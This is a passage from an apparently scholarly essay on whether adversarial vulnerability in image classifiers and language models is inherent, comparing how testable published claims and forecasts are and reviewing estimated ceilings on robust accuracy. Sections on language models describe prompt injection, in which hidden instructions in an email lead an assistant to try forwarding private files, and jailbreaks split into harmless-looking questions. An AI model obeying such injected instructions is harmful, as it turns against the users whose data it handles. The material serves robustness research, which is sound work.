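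A deadline makes both kinds of claim scoreable, but it also turns them into claims about what defenders will have done by that date. If nobody reaches 80% robust accuracy by 2030, the reason could be that no such classifier exists, that training one costs too much, or that few people tried. A correct pessimistic forecast therefore only weakly supports the view that vulnerability is inherent. A limit on data and computation suits that view better, because it makes the claim about what a defender would need.

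### The claims in their original wording

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the best-known early explanation. They argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they are too linear, and that the model families of the time could be considered "intrinsically flawed". Shafahi and colleagues called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm, but they suspected that adversarially trained MNIST classifiers were near the limit. Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness may be at odds with ordinary accuracy. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, made a more sweeping claim. Its article *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) states that even the most advanced systems of the time were vulnerable.

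Later claims concern language models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues warned that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". They retitled the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, and changed "may fail" to "may be failing" in the abstract. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, may never be fully preventable. OpenAI wrote the same month that the problem is unlikely ever to be completely solved.

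Other people made numerical predictions. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group at Berkeley ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues predicted in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%.

| Claim | What it specifies | What it leaves open | What would have refuted it |
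|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues: networks are vulnerable mainly because they are too linear | Several model types, datasets and a one-step attack | How to measure linearity, and how much of the vulnerability it explains | Accurate, strongly non-linear networks that are just as vulnerable |
| Shafahi and colleagues: adversarially trained MNIST classifiers are probably near the limit | Dataset, norm, training method | How near | An MNIST classifier that withstands much larger changes |
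| Tsipras and colleagues: robustness may be at odds with accuracy | An artificial dataset and an attacker | Which real datasets behave the same way | For a given real dataset, one classifier with top scores for both |
| *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*: even the most advanced systems are vulnerable | Systems that existed in 2023 | The attacker, and how often an attack has to work | An advanced system of 2023 that no attack could fool |
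| Rando and colleagues: another decade may bring no meaningful progress | Field and period | What progress would be "meaningful" | Nothing, because of the "may" |
| *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* | Field and date | How to measure progress | A gain in security on a measure that both sides accept |
| National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI: prompt injection may never be fully solved | Type of attack | Date, attacker's effort, any level short of perfection | Nothing that anyone could observe |
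| Steinhardt's forecasters: 70.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by June 2022 | Dataset, score, date | How to treat scores that a later attack lowers | A result far from 70.4% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues: robust accuracy levels off at about 90% | Dataset, norm, training method | When anyone will have the computation to check | A model of this kind clearly above 90% under the strongest attacks |

### Linearity as an explanation

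The argument that many small pixel changes add up can be written as a formula. If an image has n pixels and the model's weights have average size m, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can shift the model's weighted sum by εmn. For an MNIST digit (n = 784) with weights of average size 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 9.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by only about 0.35, which fits the finding that training on random noise gave almost no protection.

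Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether different networks make the same mistakes, as they should if they all behave roughly like the same linear model. They attacked a deep network, then gave the altered digits to a simple linear classifier and an RBF network, which is much less linear. When both the deep network and the linear classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When both the deep network and the RBF network were wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time.

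The difference supports the explanation, but 54.3% is still far above the 11% expected if wrong answers fell evenly on the nine other digits. The RBF network agreed with the linear classifier nearly as often (53.6%), and Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network has a strong linear component too. They may be right, but without an independent measure of linearity, they could have counted either high or low agreement as support. A fairer test would be to rank several networks by linearity before attacking them and then check whether the ranking predicts their vulnerability.

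"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" had more success in ruling out other explanations. If the vulnerability came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging many networks should cancel them out. But an attack on a group of twelve networks produced an error rate of 91.1%, and an attack aimed at only one member still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%. The paper also tested the idea that a model would resist attack if it learned what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart. Such a model misclassified 97.5% of the altered digits. These results refute the general claims that averaging or learning the distribution of the data is enough, although another method of either kind could still work.

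The harder question is whether a strongly non-linear network can be both accurate and robust. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper networks with RBF-like units, but every version non-linear enough to resist the attack performed badly even on its training data. They suggested that easily trained models are also easy to fool, and that better training methods might one day remove this trade-off. Despite the phrase "intrinsically flawed", this would make the vulnerability contingent. They set no deadline for finding such methods, so later failures to train these networks could not refute the claim.

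Their own results also count against reading "intrinsically flawed" literally. They point out that a network with at least one hidden layer and enough units can represent a function that resists attack, whereas a shallow linear model cannot. Adversarial training also removed most of their deep network's errors without changing the type of network. Either the type was not the main obstacle, or training made the network less linear in the way that matters. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

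### The suspected limit on MNIST

Shafahi and colleagues based their suspicion about MNIST on curves showing the share of digits an attacker could get misclassified at each ℓ2 budget. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 56 × 56 and 112 × 112 and adversarially trained a classifier at each size. Each doubling of the image's width doubled the budget needed to fool the classifier, matching how the limit scales in their theorem. The curves also rose suddenly beyond a certain budget, as expected from their bound for the cube.

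Neither pattern shows that the classifiers were near the limit. If adversarial training does equally well at every size, the budget will double whether the classifiers are close to the limit or far below it. A sudden rise appears whenever most digits lie at about the same distance from the classifier's boundary, which can happen at any level of robustness.

The same experiment gives better evidence that some vulnerability is contingent. Without adversarial training, classifiers for the enlarged digits were far easier to fool than those for the originals. The theorem about enlarged images guarantees that a classifier for the large digits could have been as robust as the one for the small digits, so the extra vulnerability must have come from training. Results from the ordinary classifiers alone could have wrongly suggested that these larger images are inherently harder to defend.

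Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed this at least partly to a tighter limit on how robust a classifier can be for photographs, whose classes are more varied and spread out. This is plausible, but a training method that copes less well with varied images would produce the same gap, and they did not measure how spread out either dataset is. They concede that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images. Attacks on existing classifiers could therefore never confirm that those classifiers are near the limit, though a better classifier could refute it.

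### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict for an artificial dataset. A 2014 result had already contradicted the stronger claim that training for robustness always lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarially altered MNIST digits, its error rate on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network, adversarial training reduced the error rate from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs. The attack they trained against was weak, so resisting a stronger one might still require giving up accuracy.

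Results on photographs fit the pessimistic claim better. Four models on the RobustBench leaderboard, published between 2019 and 2022, classify 88% to 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and have robust accuracies of about 60%. The best ordinary classifiers get nearly 100% of unaltered images right, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. A loss of about ten points is large, but it was measured with particular training methods, and other methods might lose less. The claim of an inherent conflict on CIFAR-10 could be tested if it were written as, for instance, "no classifier with at least 98% ordinary accuracy can exceed 80% robust accuracy at 8/255."

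### Another decade without progress

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando and colleagues argue that researchers have moved to problems that are harder to define, so the field may not be able to tell whether it is improving. They do not claim that robust language models are impossible. Resisting small pixel changes was a simplified problem with a fixed limit on the attacker's changes and a clear score, and it remains largely unsolved. Language model safety usually lacks both, because an attacker may write anything and "harmful" has no formal definition.

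Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence could exploit this by running the same judge internally and blocking everything it flags. It would then get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful answers. Some judges are also too strict and count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the content is useless. Getting the model to repeat a harmful passage the attacker already has would also count as a successful attack, although the attacker learns nothing.

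A defence can also score well by making the model useless, for example by refusing every request. A testable claim about language models must therefore specify both a minimum level of usefulness and a maximum rate of successful attacks. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat an attack on the system that someone else tested.

"Unlearning", the removal of information from a trained model, is an example of a research problem that has become less well defined. Researchers originally wanted a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a certain training example, and exact solutions existed. They now try to remove whole subjects, such as the Harry Potter books or knowledge about biological weapons. Information about a subject may be spread over many documents and overlap with things the model should keep, so it's unclear what would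 count as complete success.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average than older ones, but say that security against the worst case has barely improved, because attackers can still get harmful answers from most models. Whether the new title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, is correct depends on which standard is used. If a jailbreak that once took an amateur five minutes now takes an expert a week, nothing has changed under a definition of security that counts only whether any attack exists, but most people who run such a system would call it progress. The title's claim could be tested if it referred to a measure with a fixed amount of effort, such as the share of harmful requests that experts can get answered within 40 hours.

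Another objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks. An image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a language model could refuse every request to explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. This shows that a filter for single answers isn't enough, but not that the problem as a whole is harder than classifying images, since a developer may be able to accept some unnecessary refusals.

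Their warning weakens the case for treating slow progress as evidence that vulnerability is inherent. Scholten, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) blame much of the past decade's slow progress on research that pursued good scores without rigorous, standard tests, and they call for simpler and more measurable objectives. If poor testing explains the lack of progress, that lack is weak evidence of what a well-run search would have found. Rando and colleagues also recommend narrower problems, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. A claim about such a problem could have a budget and a score, much like a claim about pixels, although attackers outside the laboratory would not be bound by the limit.

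### Prompt injection and the word "never"

The National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it processes instructions and data as one stream of text. This is a reason to expect the vulnerability to last as long as models work this way, but it makes the vulnerability contingent on a very common design. OpenAI instead compared prompt injection with scams and social engineering, which people reduce but never eliminate.

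As predictions, both statements are nearly impossible to refute. A system that stopped all but one attack in a million would not have "fully" solved the problem, and a system that stopped every known attack could fail against a new one. It is also unclear whether the statements cover the model alone or the whole product. If an assistant reads a malicious email and tries to forward private files, but a separate program blocks the transfer, the injection succeeded against the model but not the product.

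The vagueness matters less if the statements are advice. A developer who hears that prompt injection will persist should limit what an assistant can do without approval, whether attacks succeed 1% or 0.001% of the time. The vagueness becomes a problem when someone cites the statements as evidence that no defence can work, because neither organisation reported an experiment or a proof of that.

Prompt injection is easier to score than many other attacks on language models. Rando and colleagues note that the attacker's goal is often concrete, such as making the model send an email, so a test can check directly whether it happened. The hard parts are building realistic test environments and finding the strongest attacks, most of which people still write by hand. A pessimistic claim specific enough to be proved false could be that no email assistant on sale before 2029 will both complete 90%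 of its ordinary tasks and keep successful injections below one in 1,000 against paid experts with a month to prepare.

### Forecasts with numbers

Steinhardt's contest shows what a scoreable claim about robustness looks like in practice. Forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform, gave probabilities for the best results on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The others covered competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge of academic and professional subjects (MMLU), and video recognition. The results for June 2022 were:

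| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. The miss was a modest 3.8 points, and the forecasters had given a result like this a reasonable probability, whereas the results for MATH and MMLU fell outside their 90% ranges. The financial incentives were also small, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, or about $80 for each participant. The contest is some evidence that in 2021 informed people overestimated how fast robustness would improve, but a miss of this size in a single year could be due to either a hard limit or a slow year.

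Later results at least rule out a limit at 66.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy and reported that the previous best was just over 70%. Robust accuracy therefore reached the level that the forecasters had expected by June 2022, but after that date. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reviewed the next round of forecasts but scored only those for MATH and MMLU, not the one for robustness.

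Even a claim with a number and a date may leave room for dispute. Steinhardt's rule for MATH and MMLU was to take the highest credibly claimed accuracy of any system by the deadline. Readers of his review still disagreed about a later MATH score of 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. The rule against calculators was in a comment, not in the text of the forecasting question. A credible robust accuracy score can also fall within months if someone finds a better attack. A careful question would therefore specify which attacks determine the score and whether later ones can change it.

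Robustness on CIFAR-10 is usually measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of automated attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) described it as the basis of the RobustBench leaderboard's most commonly reported ranking. Using a fixed set makes scores reproducible, but it also means that a forecast about robustness becomes a forecast about performance on those particular attacks. RobustBench notes that the 58.50% it lists for one model comes from the developers' own evaluation, which used an additional attack.

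The Metaculus forecasting question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019) is much broader because it drops the limit on small changes. It therefore needs a practical substitute for "every attack", such as the 90 days without a successful attack that one contest requires. In August 2025, the median answer of its 78 forecasters was 21 September 2026. They also gave a 25% probability to dates before 18 August 2024, even though that date had passed and the question was still open. Many of the forecasts were probably out of date, so the median is weak evidence of what people believed in 2025.

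Bartoldson and colleagues' predicted limit of 90% comes closest to a testable claim about an inherent limit. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results, and extended the curves. A single model clearly above 90% would refute the prediction for this kind of training. But their best result was 74%, so the prediction extends 16 points beyond anything they observed, and a failure to reach 90% would not confirm it.

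### Whether a theorem needs a score at all

No experiment on photographs can refute a theorem whose proof and printed formula are correct (the exponent in the cube bound was not), so a theorist could object that this standard treats mathematics as prediction. But anyone who uses the theorem to argue that photograph classifiers are inherently vulnerable must also claim that photographs satisfy its assumptions, and evidence can count against that claim.

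The cube bound shows how such a test could work. With the corrected exponent and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the share of a class that is safe from attack is at most about 0.145 times the peak density U. If a certified defence correctly classified 60% of every CIFAR-10 class at this budget, at least one class would have to have a peak density of 4 or more. That would refute any claim that all the classes are more evenly spread than that, though the theorem would still be true.

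The inference works in only one direction, because the failure of every defence at this budget could mean either that the classes are spread out or that the defences are bad. The refutation would also rule out only a weak claim, since real photographs could easily have peak densities thousands of digits long. To establish a limit that affects defenders in practice, a theorist would have to show that the density is low, which can't be inferred from any number of failed defences.

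Theorems about language models need a similar addition. The result of Wolf and colleagues holds only for long enough prompts, so a company that limits prompts to 1,000 words can accept it and still believe its product is safe. A successful prompt under 1,000 words would prove the company wrong. If a pessimist predicted that such a prompt exists, refuting the prediction would require a proof that none does.

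Shafahi and colleagues are careful about this difference for most of their paper, but they end by suggesting that the limits for complex images "may be far worse than our intuition tells us". They give no figure for either the limits or the intuition, so no result could show that they were mistaken. They could have named an accuracy on CIFAR-10 that they expected no classifier to reach under adversarial perturbations of a given size.

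## Measuring how robust any classifier could be on real images

Most of the impossibility theorems apply to photographs only if the distribution of photographs has some form of concentration of measure. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues showed how to estimate concentration from a sample of images, without knowing the exact distribution or searching through every possible set of images.

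### Searching for a compact error region

A classifier's error region is the set of inputs that it gets wrong, and the inputs at risk from an attacker are those in its ε-expansion. The concentration function gives the smallest share of inputs at risk for an error region of a given size:

h(α, ε) = the minimum of μ(E_ε) over all regions E with μ(E) ≥ α

Here μ(E) is the share of inputs in region E, and E_ε is the expanded region. A classifier that gets at least a share α of ordinary inputs wrong can't have robust accuracy above 1 − h(α, ε). For example, if every region that holds 5% of photographs expands to at least 90% of them, no classifier with 5% ordinary error can exceed 10% robust accuracy. If some such region expands to only 6% of photographs, concentration doesn't rule out 94% robust accuracy.

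Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced the unknown distribution with a sample and searched only simple regions. For ℓ∞, each region was everything outside a set of boxes, and for ℓ2, each was a union of balls. They proved that the best value within these families converges to the true h as the numbers of shapes and images grow together. The regions have to be simple because complicated ones overfit. When they tried regions defined by a neural network, results on the images used for the search didn't carry over to new images.

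The search for ℓ∞ has five steps:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, so that images in dense clusters come first.
2. Take the densest share q of the images and group them into T clusters.
3. Draw a box around each cluster, and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region.
4. Expand this region by ε and count the images that it now contains.
5. Repeat with other values of q, and keep the region with the smallest expansion that still holds at least a share α of the images.

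The errors go in the sparse space between clusters because, if an error were inside a dense cluster, an attacker could alter many of that cluster's images enough to get them misclassified.

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the search found a region that held 5.9% of the test images and expanded to 18.1%. The researchers also ran the search with error rates close to those of the best robust models of the time:

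| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy of the model | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 80.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.0% | 70.8% |

They concluded that concentration could not explain the 24-point gap on CIFAR-10, and that the MNIST model was already close to the limit for ℓ∞. The conclusion about CIFAR-10 is sound, but the one about MNIST isn't. The search may miss better regions and so underestimate the ceiling on robustness, but it can't overestimate it except through sampling error. Each region it finds is therefore evidence that the ceiling is at least that high, but no search of this kind can show that a ceiling is low, as the MNIST conclusion requires.

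The ℓ2 results also test Shafahi and colleagues' assumption, in their cube bound, that data are evenly spread. If CIFAR-10 photographs filled the cube evenly, the Gaussian inequality behind that bound implies that any region containing 5% of them would contain at least 34% after being expanded by an ℓ2 distance of 0.49. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew from 5.1% to only 5.8%.

### A better search raises the ceiling

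Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used a simpler kind of region, the half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. For some Gaussian distributions, it is the region that expands least. For example, a half-space could contain the darkest 5% of photographs, ranked by average brightness. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 changes an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so an attacker with that limit could move only slightly brighter images into the region. The algorithm tries directions based on the main ways in which the images vary, places the cut so that about a fraction α of the images lies on one side, and keeps the direction whose half-space expands least.

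The researchers first tested their method on artificial Gaussian data with 784 values per input, for which they could calculate the true value. With α = 0.05 and ε = 1, the smallest possible expansion covers 25.95% of the data. Their method found a region that expanded to 26.37%. The best region from the box method expanded to 89.75%, which shows that its estimates can be far from the true value.

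The earlier method was also far off on images. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the half-space method lowered the estimated share of images at risk from 18.1% to 6.3%, which raised the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy from 81.9% to 93.7%. A classifier with 5% ordinary error can't exceed 95% even without an attacker, so concentration accounts for little more than one point of lost accuracy. For MNIST at 0.3, the ceiling rose from 92.8% to about 98%, so there is no longer reason to think that the 2018 model was near its limit.

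This is strong evidence against concentration as the main cause of vulnerability on these datasets. It is weaker evidence that a classifier could be robust in the everyday sense, because the concentration function ignores labels. Shuffling the labels of all CIFAR-10 images would leave the estimated ceiling at 93.7%. On MNIST, the estimate falls only from 98.7% to 98.0% as the budget rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If the trend continued, it would still be about 98% at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square and no classifier could recover the original digits. The estimate doesn't reflect this because it uses the true-label definition, under which an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the grey square itself.

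### Why labels lower the ceiling

Zhang and Evans object in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) that these searches put the errors in implausible places. For two Gaussian clouds with a class boundary halfway between them, the region that expands least is on the far side of one cloud. A classifier with that error region would get the easiest inputs wrong and all the difficult ones near the boundary right, whereas real classifiers tend to do the opposite.

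They therefore restricted the search to regions with enough ambiguous images, using CIFAR-10H, a set of labels from many people for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

If an image is labelled "cat", and 90% of people call it a cat and 10% call it a dog, its label uncertainty is 0.2. Label uncertainty averages below 0.1 over all test images, but it averaged between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust models got wrong. Zhang and Evans required the error region to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17.

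This restriction can lower the true limit on robustness but not raise it, because it excludes some regions and adds none. For perturbations of up to 8/255 and classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error, the estimated limit fell from about 90% to about 82%. Ambiguous images are presumably scattered among clear ones, so a region that contains enough of them is close to many other images. For perturbations of up to 4/255 and 5% ordinary error, the estimate fell only from 93.9% to 92.6%, and about half of that drop occurred because the region found using labels contained more test images.

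The best model at the time had about 66% robust accuracy and 8% ordinary error. Ordinary errors made up about 8 of the 34 percentage points it lost, concentration could explain about 2, and ambiguous labels could explain about 8 more, which leaves 16 unexplained. Bartoldson and colleagues have since reached 74% robust accuracy, so better training has removed a good part of the gap, although the comparison is rough because the ceiling on robust accuracy depends on the model's ordinary error.

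The 82% limit also applies only to classifiers that have an ordinary error rate of at least 8% and make those errors on images as ambiguous as the ones that confused the models of 2021. A more accurate classifier could exceed it. The search again used boxes, so a better method might find a higher limit even under the same restrictions.

Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation either. More than 80% of the test images have an uncertainty below 0.1, meaning over 90% of people chose the official label. One of the robust models Zhang and Evans tested failed on 40.5% of images under attack, so at least half of its failures were on images people found clear. Letting it abstain on the most ambiguous 2% raised its robust accuracy only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

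### Pairs that an attacker could make identical

Another approach, from Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal's *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), uses the original-label definition and looks for pairs of images from different classes that an attacker could turn into the same picture. Any classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair. Matching as many pairs as possible, with each image used only once, therefore gives a minimum number of failures. For example, if four cats and four dogs include two such pairs with no image in common, every classifier fails on at least two of the eight images, so accuracy under attack can't exceed 75%.

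Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, extends this to whole distributions. Moving a cat image onto a dog image costs 0 if the pair conflicts and 1 if it doesn't. If C is the lowest average cost and the classes are equally common, the smallest possible robust error is (1 − C)/2. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves it. In the example, C = 0.5, so the smallest error is 25%.

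They compared this limit with trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The gap between the networks and the limit grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. At the usual budgets the limit is uninformative, because the smallest possible error on the sampled images is zero, as *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* points out.

That paper's measurements of the distance between classes explain the zero. Its authors took each training image and found the nearest training image with a different label, then did the same for each test image. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance they found:

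| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Distance that rules out conflicts (more than 2ε) | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

No two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes conflict at any perturbation budget below 0.106 (27/255). The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few training images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels.

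Finite samples can make classes look further apart than they are. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the centres 2 apart. The clouds overlap so much that the best classifier is only 84% accurate without an attacker, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lowers the best possible accuracy to 69%. But random points in these clouds are about 78 apart, and even among 50,000 samples the closest pair would probably be about 70 apart, so the classes would look perfectly separated if judged by the distances between samples.

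Photographs differ from this example because people and classifiers can label nearly all of them correctly, so the classes can't overlap much without an attacker. They might still come within 2ε of each other in places the sample doesn't cover. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was that close to a training image of another class, so a new image probably has less than a 0.03% chance of being that close to one. Its chance of being within 2ε of some unsampled photograph of another class could be much higher. This problem affects the half-space estimates less because they depend on the share of new images that fall in a simple region, which a few thousand images are enough to measure.

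Later work has extended optimal transport to more than two classes. If an attacker could turn three images from three classes into the same picture, every classifier would fail on at least two of them, and checking all such groups among ten classes takes a great deal of computation. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) shows that ignoring conflicts among many classes at once changes the result little, and tests the resulting algorithms on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the theory to measures of error such as cross-entropy, which developers use in training because it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. This doesn't lower the accuracy ceiling, which depends only on whether each answer is right or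 wrong.

### A much lower figure from Bayes error

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) estimate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%, even with a small ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The Bayes error is the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and it is above zero if some images could belong to more than one class, such as their example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. They argue that robustness requires each image to share its label with everything within the budget, which blurs the classes and increases the Bayes error. Their ceiling also excludes inputs near the boundary between the blurred classes. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so this ceiling would leave fewer than five points to gain.

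The result is hard to reconcile with the measured accuracy of trained classifiers. Zhang and Sun derive the ceiling for every classifier, certified or not. Bartoldson and colleagues' model has a robust accuracy of 74% at 8/255, and its accuracy would be at least as high at a smaller budget. The ceiling is therefore too low unless the attacks on that model missed failures on more than 6% of the images.

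One reason is that the formula behind the figure applies the budget twice. Suppose all inputs of one class are very close to 0, all inputs of the other are very close to 2.5, and the budget is 1. A threshold at 1.25 gives 100% robust accuracy. The formula first blurs the classes into the ranges −1 to 1 and 1.5 to 3.5, which don't overlap. It then blurs them again, into −2 to 2 and 0.5 to 4.5, and counts every once-blurred input in the new overlap, between 0.5 and 2, as a failure. That is a quarter of each class, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%.

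Estimating the distribution of the images is another source of error. Zhang and Sun did this by spreading probability over a small region around each sampled image and adding the results together. With 3,072 values per image, the estimate depends heavily on how widely the probability is spread, and a wide spread can create overlap between classes that the photographs don't have.

Zhang and Sun acknowledge the evidence that real datasets are well separated, but reply that people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images in CIFAR-10H. A few careless answers could produce much of this disagreement. Even by Zhang and Sun's estimates, the Bayes error without an attacker is at most 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so most of the 32.5% of images they count as impossible to classify robustly comes from the blurring.

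### Which estimates are comparable

| Source | Dataset, norm and budget | Estimated ceiling | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | at least 92.8% | at least 1% ordinary error, labels ignored |
| Prescott and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | at least 98% | same |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 81.9% | at least 5% ordinary error, labels ignored |
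| Prescott and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 93.7% | same |
| Zhang and Evans, without labels | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | about 90% | at least 8% ordinary error |
| Zhang and Evans, with labels | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | about 82% | at least 8% ordinary error, on images as ambiguous as those that models got wrong in 2021 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.49 | at least 94.2% | at least 5% ordinary error, labels ignored |
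| *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100% | sampled images represent the gap between classes |
| Zhang and Sun | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 67.49% | the density estimate and the formula are correct |

The estimates of Mahloujifar and colleagues and of Prescott and colleagues are comparable where the dataset, norm and budget match, because they differ only in the search. The two figures from Zhang and Evans are comparable with each other. Comparing 93.7% with 82% would exaggerate the effect of labels, because a classifier with 8% ordinary error can't exceed 92% on any data. The 100% figure uses the original-label definition and assumes no minimum error. Zhang and Sun's figure is for a quarter of the usual budget, so a valid bound calculated in the same way at 8/255 would be lower.

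Neighbouring fields also lack tight bounds for realistic images. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026), which studies whether software can tell where an image came from after someone has altered it, describes computing such bounds as an open problem.

Each ceiling applies to only one kind of attack. Shifting a high-contrast picture sideways by one pixel can change some pixel values by almost 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than 8/255, although a person would barely notice. A ceiling of 94% for small pixel changes gives no information about that attack.

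### From a high ceiling to a trained classifier

The high ceilings count against the claim that no robust classifier exists for these datasets and budgets, but they don't show that anyone can train one. In the work on concentration, the robust classifier is a mathematical construction that labels inputs correctly outside the error region and incorrectly inside it. A developer would already need to know the true labels of all inputs to build it. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier may not be learnable.

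Distances between classes have a similar limitation. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and also far from the rest of its own. If a new dog picture is 0.22 from the nearest cat and 0.30 from the nearest dog, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image mislabels it, even though the classes are well separated. Datasets with equal distances between classes can also differ in difficulty. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), a smoothed version of MNIST gave lower robust accuracy than two other versions with the same distance between classes.

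*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* attributes the conflict between accuracy and robustness to current training methods rather than to the data. In its experiments, the three most robust training methods produced models that did much better on their training images than on test images, with and without an attacker. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved their robust accuracy on test images. The improvement supports the paper's explanation, since only the training method changed. But a shortage of training images would also produce a large gap, so the experiments don't show how much a better method could achieve with the same images.

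## Experiments in which the best possible classifier is known

Experiments on photographs can't easily show whether a model is vulnerable because of a poor training method or a difficult task, since nobody knows the distribution the photographs come from. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating images from a known distribution. They check whether the Bayes-optimal classifier for that distribution is robust, then train ordinary models on the images and attack them. If the optimal classifier is robust and a trained model is not, the vulnerability comes from how the model learned and not from the task.

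### Synthetic faces and digits

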